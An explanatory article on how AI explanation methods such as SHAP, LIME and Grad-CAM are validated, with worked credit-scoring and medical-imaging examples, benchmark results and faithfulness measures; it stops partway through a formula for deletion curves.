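# Validating AI explanation methods through case studies in healthcare, finance and transport

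## What is an explanation method, and what does validating one involve?

An explanation method is a technique that produces an account of why an AI model gave a particular output. Many of the models that score loan applications, read medical scans or flag suspicious card payments combine their inputs in ways too complex for even their developers to follow. Explanation methods are meant to compensate for this. Validating one means finding out whether its explanations describe the model accurately and whether they help the people who receive them. Both matter to hospitals, lenders and transport operators, because their staff act on model outputs and are often held accountable for doing so.

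### One refused loan

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a model on the German Credit dataset, a set of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany that researchers still use for experiments. The model put one applicant's chance of being a bad risk at 70%, above the researchers' 25% cut-off for refusal. The applicant had asked for 48 months to repay, against an average of about 18 among approved applicants, and had between 0 and 200 marks in a checking account. The form of an explanation for this refusal depends on the explanation method.

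A feature attribution gives each input a score for its influence on the output. The best-known method, SHAP, gave the largest score here to the length of the loan and the next largest to the account balance, both towards refusal, while the applicant's credit history counted towards approval. Few applicants would know what to do with a SHAP score such as +0.135. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes thousands of altered copies of the application and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the original more heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. They apply only to applications similar to this one, and whoever runs LIME has to decide how similar.

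For images, the scores become a heat map, which colours the regions that influenced the output. Heat maps are more common in radiology than in lending, where they would be needed only if the system also read images such as scanned payslips. Grad-CAM, a standard technique, works out how strongly each pattern detected by a late layer of the network affects the score for a given answer, then colours the places where the influential patterns occur. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that heat maps show which part of an image mattered but not how it mattered. In Rudin's example, the maps supporting "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" for the same photograph of a dog look almost identical.

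Some explanations use no scores. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) suggests showing a loan officer past applicants who resemble the current one and got the same recommendation. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the decision to change. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a lender refuses someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have secured the loan. For the German applicant, the change might be a shorter repayment period. Usually many different changes would alter the decision, and a person can't always make the smallest one.

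A concept-based explanation replaces raw inputs with categories that people use. A model that reads a year of bank transactions may have thousands of inputs, and "irregular income" would mean more to a loan officer than a score for every payment. The difficulty is showing that anything inside the model corresponds to the category. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that researchers have no settled definition of a concept.

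More recently, developers have used language models to write out the reasons. Van den Bulck and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the applicant's details, the averages among approved applicants and the three largest SHAP scores, and it wrote a letter calling the 48 months "dramatically longer than the average of around 18 months among approved applicants". Anyone can understand the letter, but the comparison came from the averages in the prompt, and nothing in the SHAP scores shows that the credit model compares anyone with approved applicants. The letter explains the SHAP scores, which in turn explain the credit model, and errors can enter at either step.

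### How SHAP divides up a score

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Suppose that low income alone adds 1 to an applicant's risk score, high debt alone adds 2, and both together add 5. The pair adds 2 more than the sum of the separate effects, with no obvious way to divide that surplus between the inputs. Shapley's method introduces the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds.

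| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 1 | 4 |
| Debt, then income | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 2 | 3 |

Income gets 2 and debt gets 3, which sum to 5. For an input *i* among *n* inputs, with *v(S)* standing for the model's output when it has only the inputs in the set *S*, the general formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that only this way of scoring inputs meets three conditions: the scores and a baseline add up to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when its contribution to the model rises.

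Most models cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with an average over other applicants, and the choice of those applicants affects the scores. Each added input also doubles the number of sets, so software relies on shortcuts. The German Credit model, with 17 inputs, has 131,072 sets.

SHAP scores divide up the output that the model gave, but they are easy to misread as the effect of changing each input. Debt scored 3 in the example, but clearing the debt would cut the risk score by 4, from 5 to 1. Raising the income instead would cut it by 3, although income scored only 2. Finding out what a change would do requires a counterfactual.

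### Explaining a model afterwards, or building one that people can read

Explanations like these are post-hoc when a method computes them after the fact, for a model that was not built to be understood directly. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to follow, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. On this argument, a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would make the original model unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong and the user cannot tell which. Rudin also disputes that simplicity reduces accuracy when the inputs are meaningful columns of data, as in lending. In criminal justice, a three-rule model that uses only age and number of past crimes predicts re-arrest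 as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial tool that needs more than 130 factors.

This seems persuasive for tabular data but less so for other kinds. Moshkovitz and colleagues, Rudin among them, accept that many modern models, including large language models, have no known interpretable form, so post-hoc methods are often the only ones available. Claims that a model is interpretable also need checking. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of attention, a component of language models. Some researchers took it for a built-in record of which words mattered, until later experiments cast doubt on this.

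### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what a human expert would say, whether or not the model worked that way. Usefulness is how much it improves the user's performance on their own task. Researchers often conflate these three properties, and their terms vary. For example, *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), a framework from staff of the US Food and Drug Administration, uses "fidelity" for faithfulness.

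An explanation can have any one of the three without the others. For example, a loan officer who has to catch a model's wrong refusals might use software that lists exactly the inputs that drove each refusal, but under names like "bureau variable 14" and "derived ratio 7". The list is faithful, but no credit expert would put it that way, and the officer catches no more errors than before.

Now suppose the software gives high debt and a short credit history as the reasons for every refusal, whatever the model computed. An expert would find these reasons plausible, but they are false. Because they are the same for good and bad refusals, they don't help anyone tell the two apart.

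An explanation can be useful even if it reflects neither the model's calculation nor an expert's reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an imaginary text classifier with explanations like this, and the idea carries over to lending. The software would display randomly chosen financial inputs when the model is right, and random irrelevant details, such as the last digits of the form number, when it is wrong. The loan officer would soon learn to overturn the refusals that come with irrelevant details, and would make better decisions. Nobody could build this without already knowing when the model was wrong, but a milder version could arise by accident. Any tendency for explanations to look more sensible when the model is right will help users, so better decisions do not prove that an explanation describes the model accurately.

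An explanation's usefulness also depends on the user's task. Telling a rejected 55-year-old applicant that the model would have approved the loan at age 50 does not help them borrow next year. Górski (2026) notes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that evidence of a model discriminating by age could still serve as an argument in court.

Requiring explanations to be plausible can be a problem when the model itself relies on the wrong features. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to separate wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, and three did after seeing LIME explanations that highlighted the snow. The same students answered twice and there was no comparison group, so a second look may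 account for some of the change. The explanations were useful because they were implausible, since no expert would identify a wolf by the snow. Lago and colleagues want a method to pass plausibility checks before clinicians try it out. This saves clinicians' time, but a low score may reflect a fault in the model rather than in the explanation. They give the example of a classifier that relies on patient information in the background of a scan, where an accurate heat map would miss the tumour.

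### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts tests of explanation methods by how close they come to real use, and researchers still work with this classification.

- **Functionally grounded evaluation** involves no people. A researcher chooses a formal stand-in for quality and computes it, for instance by blanking out the inputs with the highest scores and seeing whether the risk estimate moves. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this most appropriate once experiments with people had shown that the stand-in meant something.
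- **Human-grounded evaluation** gives people a simplified task. Volunteers might see an application and an explanation and predict what the model decided, or pick the better of two explanations. No loan officers are necessary, so samples can be large.
- **Application-grounded evaluation** uses the real users, the real task and real data: loan officers deciding actual applications, with and without the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest a demanding baseline here, namely how much an explanation from another human being would help.

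*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues) adds that success has to be measured the way the organisation itself measures it. In fraud review, plain accuracy counts a missed $5 fraud and a missed $5,000 fraud as equal mistakes, although any merchant would consider the second one worse.

Tests of faithfulness belong mostly to the functionally grounded level, which doesn't involve people. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Testing usefulness requires people, and only an application-grounded test measures it directly.

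Few papers on explainable AI report tests with people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, collected 18,254 papers and found that 128, or 0.7%, had run any kind of human study. They searched titles and abstracts for particular phrases, so they probably missed studies mentioned only in the body of a paper. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to review 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By its count, 11% included user studies and 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness. The true share of papers with human studies, at least at those conferences, is therefore probably closer to 10% than 1%. Even so, many of the studies that Suh and colleagues accepted amounted to asking participants a yes-or-no question about whether they thought something was explainable.

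### Who the explanations are for

| | Hospitals | Banks and payment companies | Road and air transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker | Clinician | Loan officer, fraud analyst | Driver, air traffic controller |
| Person affected | Patient | Applicant, cardholder | Passenger, other road user |
| Developer | Device maker | Credit or fraud modelling team | Vehicle or software engineer |
| Auditor | Medical device regulator | Financial supervisor | Safety regulator, accident investigator |

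Decision-makers need to know, often quickly, whether to rely on a particular output. Doshi-Velez and Kim contrast a decision at the bedside with scientific work, where a user may have hours to study an explanation. The user's expertise also affects which explanations are useful. A doctor may get more from known cases with the same diagnosis, as Arya and colleagues suggest, than from a list of scores.

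Wachter and colleagues say an explanation should help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, and learn what would change it. European law gives refused borrowers some right to an explanation, though scholars disagree about which provision grants it. Van den Bulck and colleagues cite Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. Górski interprets that article as subordinate to the Consumer Credit Directive, which has its own provision on explaining credit assessments.

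Developers use explanations to find and fix faults, for example by collecting more data on a group underrepresented in the training set. They can work with an ugly or technical explanation, but an unfaithful one will lead them to the wrong fault.

Auditors care about how a model behaves across many cases. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that a question about self-driving cars may be as narrow as whether any of a listed set of sensor readings would take the car 10 centimetres off the road, or as broad as whether it drives safely in cities. An explanation of one swerve or one refused loan is of little use to an auditor until there are enough such explanations to show a pattern.

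## What can an explanation be checked against?

A lender can check a credit model's predictions against the loans that later defaulted, and a hospital can check a diagnosis against a biopsy, but there is no such record for checking an explanation. Although developers can read every weight in a neural network, the weights do not contain a list of reasons to compare with an explanation such as a heat map.

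It is also unclear what such a list would contain. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two kinds of ground truth, or reference answer: which inputs are actually related to the outcome in the world, and which inputs influence the model's output, sensibly or not. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) points out that users often assume an input that influences a model must be related to the outcome, which is sometimes false.

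When the correct explanation is unknown, researchers use substitutes. They plant a cause in artificial data, use models whose rule they already know, ask experts to mark what matters, teach a model a known shortcut, or change part of the input and record what happens to the output.

### An input that the model needs but that predicts nothing

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure. Blood pressure also rises with age, but the disease is equally common at every age. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) use a case like this in *Explainable AI needs formalization* to show why the two kinds of ground truth can conflict.

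Let *z* be the target, 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let *d* be the effect of age on blood pressure. The model receives blood pressure, x₁ = z + d, and age, x₂ = d, both measured as differences from the average. The best model is x₁ − x₂, because (z + d) − d = z.

| Patient | z | d | x₁ (blood pressure) | x₂ (age) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ill, older | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
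| B: ill, younger | 1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| C: healthy, older | −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| D: healthy, younger | −1 | −2 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Age alone is useless for diagnosis here, since one of the two older patients is ill and so is one of the two younger ones. Blood pressure alone is unreliable because it is higher in C, who is healthy, than in B, who is ill. Subtracting age from blood pressure classifies all four patients correctly. Statisticians call an input like age a suppressor variable. It is not associated with the target, but it helps the model remove irrelevant variation from an input that is.

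For a weighted sum like this one, the SHAP score of an input is its weight times its distance from its average. Patient B therefore gets −1 for blood pressure and +2 for age. A doctor reading those scores might conclude that the patient's youth is evidence of the disease, although young people are no more likely to have it than anyone else.

Whether SHAP has made an error depends on what the explanation is used for. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model doesn't need has to see age on the list, because a model with only blood pressure would misdiagnose B and C. But listing age would mislead a researcher looking for risk factors. It might also mislead a doctor checking the model against medical knowledge, who could then reject a model that is always right.

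"The model uses age" can mean that the output changes when someone edits only the age field, or that it changes when the patient gets older. Editing the field can change the output even if ageing does not, because blood pressure may rise by the same amount as age and cancel out its effect. Haufe and colleagues therefore doubt that it is clear what people mean when they say a model bases its decision on an input.

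They propose a formal requirement, the statistical association property, which a method has if it gives non-zero scores only to inputs that, taken alone, are statistically associated with the target. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out algebraically how common methods behave on a two-input problem with a suppressor. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients all gave the suppressor a non-zero score. Looking only at the highest-scoring inputs would not solve this, because the suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input. A few methods, all of which use the correlations in the data as well as the model, gave the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of these, Pattern, scores each input by how closely it varies with the model's output across the data. In the table above, age averages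 zero both among patients the model calls ill and among those it calls healthy, so its Pattern score is zero.

This matters outside medicine too. If an auditor finds that a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex, the model might be favouring one sex or subtracting the effect of sex from some other input, and the weight alone does not show which. Wilming and colleagues found that a counterfactual, the smallest change that reverses a decision, also generally includes a change to the suppressor, which would alter the model's output but not the disease.

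Even a simple model such as x₁ − x₂ can be misread. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) notes that anyone who reads its weights as measures of importance will think the two inputs contribute equally. Haufe and colleagues take this as evidence that nobody can interpret even a simple model without knowing how its training data arose. That weakens Rudin's case for interpretable models somewhat, but an interpretable model still seems better here. A doctor will probably understand "blood pressure minus the usual value for that age" at once, whereas a score of +2 for age doesn't show that the model is making this comparison.

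The statistical association property also runs into difficulty because some inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a warning lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is on, and each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither switch alone is associated with the lamp, although together they determine it completely. A method with the property would have to score both switches at zero. Wilming and colleagues call their definition of importance tentative and leave interacting inputs to later work. The property seems a reasonable demand when the user wants to know which individual inputs are related to the outcome, but too strict as a general definition of a correct explanation.

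### Artificial data, known rules and interventions

Researchers who generate their own data know what determines the outcome because they built it in. Lago and colleagues at the FDA, whose framework separates plausibility from fidelity, compared two heat-map methods on a network trained to find lesions. They used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a single lesion at a known position. Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and records the effect, matched the lesions' positions much better than Eigen CAM, which summarises the network's overall pattern of activity.

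A planted cause can be used to test whether an explanation identifies something known to be in the data, but it does not guarantee that the model uses that cause. If the software that inserts the lesions also leaves a faint texture across the whole image, a network could learn to detect the texture instead. An accurate heat map would then cover the entire breast and score badly.

One way round this is to replace the trained network with a hand-written rule, so that the correct explanation follows from the rule. But a hand-written rule has no layers or internal signals, so it can only test methods that feed in inputs and record outputs, such as LIME. It can't test Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal signals. Other benchmarks train a network on examples labelled by a formula and treat the formula as the correct explanation. That brings back the earlier problem, because the network may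 not have learned the formula.

Interventions get the reference answer from the trained model itself. For a part *S* of an input *x*, the importance of the part is the change in the output *f* when the part is missing:

g(S) = f(x) − f(x without S)

It is hard to remove part of a real photograph cleanly. Covering a bird's wing with a black rectangle may affect the network's output because the training images had no black rectangles there. The framework of Miró-Nicolau and colleagues builds on FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds that avoids this problem by including birds with missing parts in the training data.

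Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the idea to three kinds of data. Their images are black-and-white silhouettes of 47 kinds of bird. To get time series, they traced each silhouette's outline and recorded its distance from the centre of the bird at up to 1,251 points, so that a wing becomes a stretch of the series. Their table has three numerical inputs, each divided into 100 steps, and a label that depends on whether

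0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2)

exceeds 0.6. An intervention on the table lowers one input by one step. Because the reference comes from the model's own outputs, it remains valid when the model is poor, as the time-series model was.

They tested nine methods. The scores below measure how similarly a method and the reference distribute importance over the input, with 1 for a perfect match. The gradient is how fast the output changes as each input changes, and integrated gradients averages this along a path from a blank input to the real one. KernelSHAP is a standard way to estimate SHAP scores. RISE repeatedly hides random parts of the input to find which parts the output depends on.

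| Method | Images | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.38 | not tested | 0.98 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.38 | not tested | 0.64 |
| RISE | 0.34 | 0.52 | not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.34 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| LIME | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.56 |

No method came close to matching the reference on images or time series. The gradient's score of 0.98 on the tabular data is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient and the reference are nearly the same calculation. The reference is the change in the output when an input is lowered by a hundredth of its range, which is almost the definition of a gradient.

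SHAP is at a disadvantage here because the reference is the effect of removing or lowering one input, and a correct SHAP score can differ from that effect, as it did in the earlier loan example. KernelSHAP's failure on time series probably has a simpler cause. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it treated every point in the series as a separate input.

The ranking also depends on the measure of agreement. A second measure for images tests whether the important regions score higher than randomly chosen ones. On this measure, LIME got 0.93 and the gradient got 0.50, no better than a random map. LIME did well because the software first cut each picture into segments, which separated the bird from the background, but LIME was still poor at identifying which parts of the bird mattered.

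Any benchmark that removes one part at a time has another weakness. If a bird's beak and wings are each enough to identify it, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the reference answer is zero for both.

Benchmarks like these are better at exposing bad methods than at certifying good ones. A method that fails on a silhouette of a bird deserves little confidence on a chest X-ray, provided the benchmark tested for the kind of explanation the method was built to give. Passing the benchmark does not rule out failure on real data, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe their framework as a complement to tests in real applications.

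### Heat maps and radiologists' outlines

On real scans, the usual reference is a radiologist's outline of the abnormality. Later studies followed the approach of two early studies of chest X-rays.

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven heat-map methods on networks that looked for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others drew outlines of the same X-rays independently, so that the heat maps could compete against people. The researchers turned each heat map into an outline by keeping only its brighter areas, and scored it in two ways:

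- **Overlap** is the area that two outlines share, divided by the total area they cover between them. If each covers 100 pixels and they share 50, the overlap is 50/150, or 0.33.
- **Hit rate** is how often the map's single brightest point falls inside the reference outline.

Grad-CAM did best of the seven, but its overlap was on average about a quarter worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and the gap in hit rate was slightly larger. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at about three-quarters. Grad-CAM did worst on small or irregular abnormalities, perhaps because of its low resolution. It produced a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which the software stretched over an image about 2,000 pixels wide, so one cell was larger than many lesions.

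The human outlines were not very consistent either. Even for an enlarged heart, where the radiologists agreed most, their average overlap was only 0.72. Grad-CAM had higher overlap than the second group for two of the ten findings, both changes in lung tissue whose edges are hard to define.

The network was extremely good at identifying which X-rays showed support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, scoring 0.969 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the brightest point of the heat map fell on the device only 36% of the time. The map might have been wrong, or the network might have recognised these X-rays by something other than the device, such as signs that the patient was very ill, in which case the map was right. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

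Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) showed in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* that a high overlap is just as hard to interpret. They tested eight methods on 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax (air trapped outside the lung) and 14,863 for pneumonia. Their score treats every pixel as a separate prediction and reaches 1 if the map picks out all of the abnormality and nothing else. They also scored the average of all the experts' markings in the training and validation data, which is the same for every patient and requires no model.

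| | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Worst heat-map method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of experts' markings | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heat-map method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

XRAI was the only method that clearly beat the average on either dataset. An "explanation" unconnected to the model could therefore outscore most real ones, because pneumonia tends to appear in similar places in different patients.

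XRAI agreed best with the experts, but it failed a different test and was among the methods least sensitive to what the network had learned. Arun and colleagues replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer, until no trained weights remained. A method that describes the network should then produce very different maps, but XRAI's maps still resembled the originals more than the maps of two randomly chosen patients resembled each other.

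Overlap with an expert's outline measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the outline records where a radiologist sees disease, not which parts of the image the network used. Overlap is a sensible measure when a saliency map is meant to show a doctor where to look. For that purpose, however, Arun and colleagues recommend training a network to locate the abnormality directly, and the results in their table support this.

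Arun and colleagues also trained the same type of network twice from different starting points and compared the heat maps. For pneumothorax, only two of the eight methods scored above 0.5 for similarity, on a scale where identical maps score 1. Such low similarity would worry a hospital that updates its software regularly, but it doesn't prove that the maps are unfaithful, since two networks can reach the same diagnosis in different ways.

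Newer studies cover other scans and networks but mostly use the same kind of reference. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist examined 150 Grad-CAM maps of three-dimensional scans without knowing which model they came from. The radiologist judged that 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan and none pointed to the core of the lesion. The developers were promoting a rival model with its own built-in maps, and the result rests on one person's judgement, but neither fact easily explains a count of zero out of 150. *MedicalPatchNet*, which presents another network with built-in explanations, uses the outlines that Saporta and colleagues collected as its reference.

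Some researchers use a looser standard than a match with the abnormality. *Explainable Deep Learning for COVID-19 and Pneumonia Classification in Chest X-ray Images* compares heat maps with hand-drawn outlines of the lungs and looks for strong scores on bones, image borders and background. This is a coarse test of plausibility but a more practical way to find shortcuts, because a network should almost certainly not diagnose pneumonia from the image border. A map that stays inside the lungs proves little, since the average of the experts' markings would also pass.

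Experts can also judge explanations after seeing them. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies up to November 2025 in which clinicians assessed explanations of medical images. They excluded 90 other papers at the final stage of selection because no health professional had assessed the explanations. They also rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, which would include the study in which a single radiologist judged 150 maps. More clinicians would make such judgements more stable, but they still would not test faithfulness. Haufe and colleagues point out that experts may reject a correct explanation because the model has found a real pattern that medicine doesn't yet know about. Experts may also accept a false explanation because it looks familiar.

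### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People often justify heat maps as a way to catch models that are right for the wrong reasons. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical example, a network trained to detect hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. The experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which a model relied on the snow behind wolves, suggests that explanations can reveal such problems, though snow is easy to see and recognise as irrelevant. Adebayo and colleagues examined what happens when the user doesn't know what to look for.

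In one study, researchers deliberately put shortcuts in the training images. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. Other networks learned from images with a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers then tested whether each network relied on its shortcut. For example, they added the tag to X-rays from other age groups and counted how often the network switched its answer to "pre-puberty". They labelled a network as relying on the shortcut if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut. This test is a stronger reference than a radiologist's outline because it shows what the model does.

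When the researchers knew about the shortcut and ran the explanations on images that contained it, heat maps picked out the tag and the stripes but were worse at revealing the blur. They also highlighted the shortcut for networks that did not rely on it. When the researchers used only ordinary images, as someone unaware of the shortcut would, none of the methods reliably separated the faulty networks from the sound ones.

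Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw heat maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw scores from a concept-based method called TCAV. A comparison group saw only the predictions. No type of explanation helped participants recognise the faulty models unless they had been warned about possible shortcuts. Even then, only TCAV helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

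TCAV is of limited use to someone who doesn't already suspect a problem, because the user has to supply examples of the concept to test. A hospital could test whether a model depends on hospital tags, but only if somebody thought of them first. The participants were also judging dogs, not X-rays, and a radiologist might be quicker to notice something odd in a scan. Expertise probably wouldn't help much with a blur or a scanner setting.

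Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) disputed part of this in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, showing that the similarity scores Adebayo and colleagues had used for heat maps barely distinguish good maps from useless ones. In a simple test case, an ideal map scored 1.000 for detecting a known shortcut, and random noise scored 0.965. This is a serious objection to the numerical comparisons, but it does not affect the study with 200 participants.

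Their alternative was to train a classifier to examine the explanations. For each of three shortcuts, they first trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using pictures of simple shapes. The classifier then learned to tell from a single explanation which kind of network it came from, and was tested on networks left out of its training. Guessing would be right half the time. With heat maps, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square in the corner, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole picture. With influential training images, it was right between 80% and 89% of the time. The explanations therefore contained information about the shortcut, often in a form that people could not see.

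It is hard to see how a hospital would use this classifier. It learned from 140 networks that the researchers had already labelled as faulty or sound, all with the same shortcut, but a hospital usually has one network and no labels. The shortcut was unknown only in that nobody described it to the classifier, which had plenty of examples to learn from.

A user who finds a suspicious input still has to work out how the model uses it. A network for detecting fractures might use the type of scanner as a shortcut, because one scanner served the ward with the most fractures. Or the scanner type might be a suppressor, which the network uses to correct for differences in brightness between machines. In either case, a feature attribution could highlight the scanner type, and changing it could alter the output. To distinguish the two, someone has to check the training data to see whether fractures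 were more common on some scanners than on others.

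## How is faithfulness measured, and why do the measures disagree?

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same loan refusal. If SHAP ranks the length of the loan first and LIME ranks the account balance first, the lender needs a way to tell which is closer to what the model did. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) warns that reliable general-purpose measures for this are lacking. Yet Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality, in 41 families.

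Many measures of faithfulness involve changing the input, running the model again, and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies. They differ in what is changed and what counts as a good result, and these differences can reverse a ranking of explanation methods.

### One refusal, two best explanations

Suppose a lender's model gives each applicant a refusal score:

s(x) = 0.6 · max(x₁, x₂) + 0.4 · x₃

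Here x₁ is 1 if the applicant has missed a card payment, x₂ is 1 if they have missed a loan payment, and x₃ is 1 if their debts are high. Missing both kinds of payment counts no more than missing one. This applicant has all three problems, so the score is 1. Removing an input means setting it to 0.

Some explanations simply name the inputs that mattered. DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures for these in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which the inputs are words. With R standing for the named inputs:

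sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with R removed)

Sufficiency is how much the score falls when the model receives only the named inputs. Lower is better, and 0 means that those inputs alone produce the whole score. Comprehensiveness is how much the score falls when the model receives everything except the named inputs, so higher is better.

| Reason named | Score with only this input | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
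|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed card payment (x₁) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| High debt (x₃) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The missed card payment is a better explanation than high debt by sufficiency but a worse one by comprehensiveness. Both calculations are correct. The missed card payment would produce more of the score by itself than high debt would, but removing it doesn't change the score, because the missed loan payment keeps the score up.

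The two measures still disagree when an explanation contains two reasons. "Missed card payment and high debt" has the better sufficiency (a perfect 0, against 0.4), but "missed card payment and missed loan payment" has the better comprehensiveness (0.6, against 0.4). The explanations being compared also have to be the same length, because naming every input always gives a sufficiency of 0.

For explanations that give each input a number, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity:

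infidelity = average of ( φ·I − [ s(x) − s(x − I) ] )²

I is a change to the input, and φ is the list of feature attribution scores. Multiplying each score by the change in its input and adding the results gives φ·I, the fall in output that the explanation predicts. The square brackets contain the actual fall. The researcher squares the difference between the predicted and actual falls, repeats this for many changes, and averages the results, so a perfect explanation scores 0.

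The formula does not specify which changes to try. If 0 stands for a missing input, the refused applicant's SHAP scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Occlusion, a simpler method, scores each input by how much the model's output falls when only that input is missing, which gives 0, 0 and 0.4.

| Inputs removed | Actual fall | Fall predicted by SHAP | Fall predicted by occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
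| x₂ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| x₃ | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

How a researcher changes the inputs largely determines which explanation has the lowest infidelity. If the researcher removes one input at a time, occlusion has an infidelity of 0 and SHAP has 0.06. If the researcher removes pairs, SHAP still has 0.06 but occlusion has 0.12, so the ranking reverses. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that occlusion is the best possible explanation when each change removes a single input, the gradient is best when each change is a tiny adjustment to a single input, and Shapley values are best when the changes remove random groups of inputs with a particular weighting.

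The same paper examines sensitivity, which is how much an explanation varies when the input barely changes. Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee a good explanation, because an explanation that is identical for every applicant gets the best possible score.

### Deletion curves and unfamiliar inputs

Heat maps rank thousands of pixels, so researchers often delete the pixels one after another, starting with the most important, and plot the model's output as they go. A steep early fall suggests that the map found pixels the network depends on. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual summary of this deletion curve, which is the average fall over L deletions:

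AOPC = [ sum over k = 1 to L of ( s(x) − s(x after k deletions) ) ] / (L + 1)

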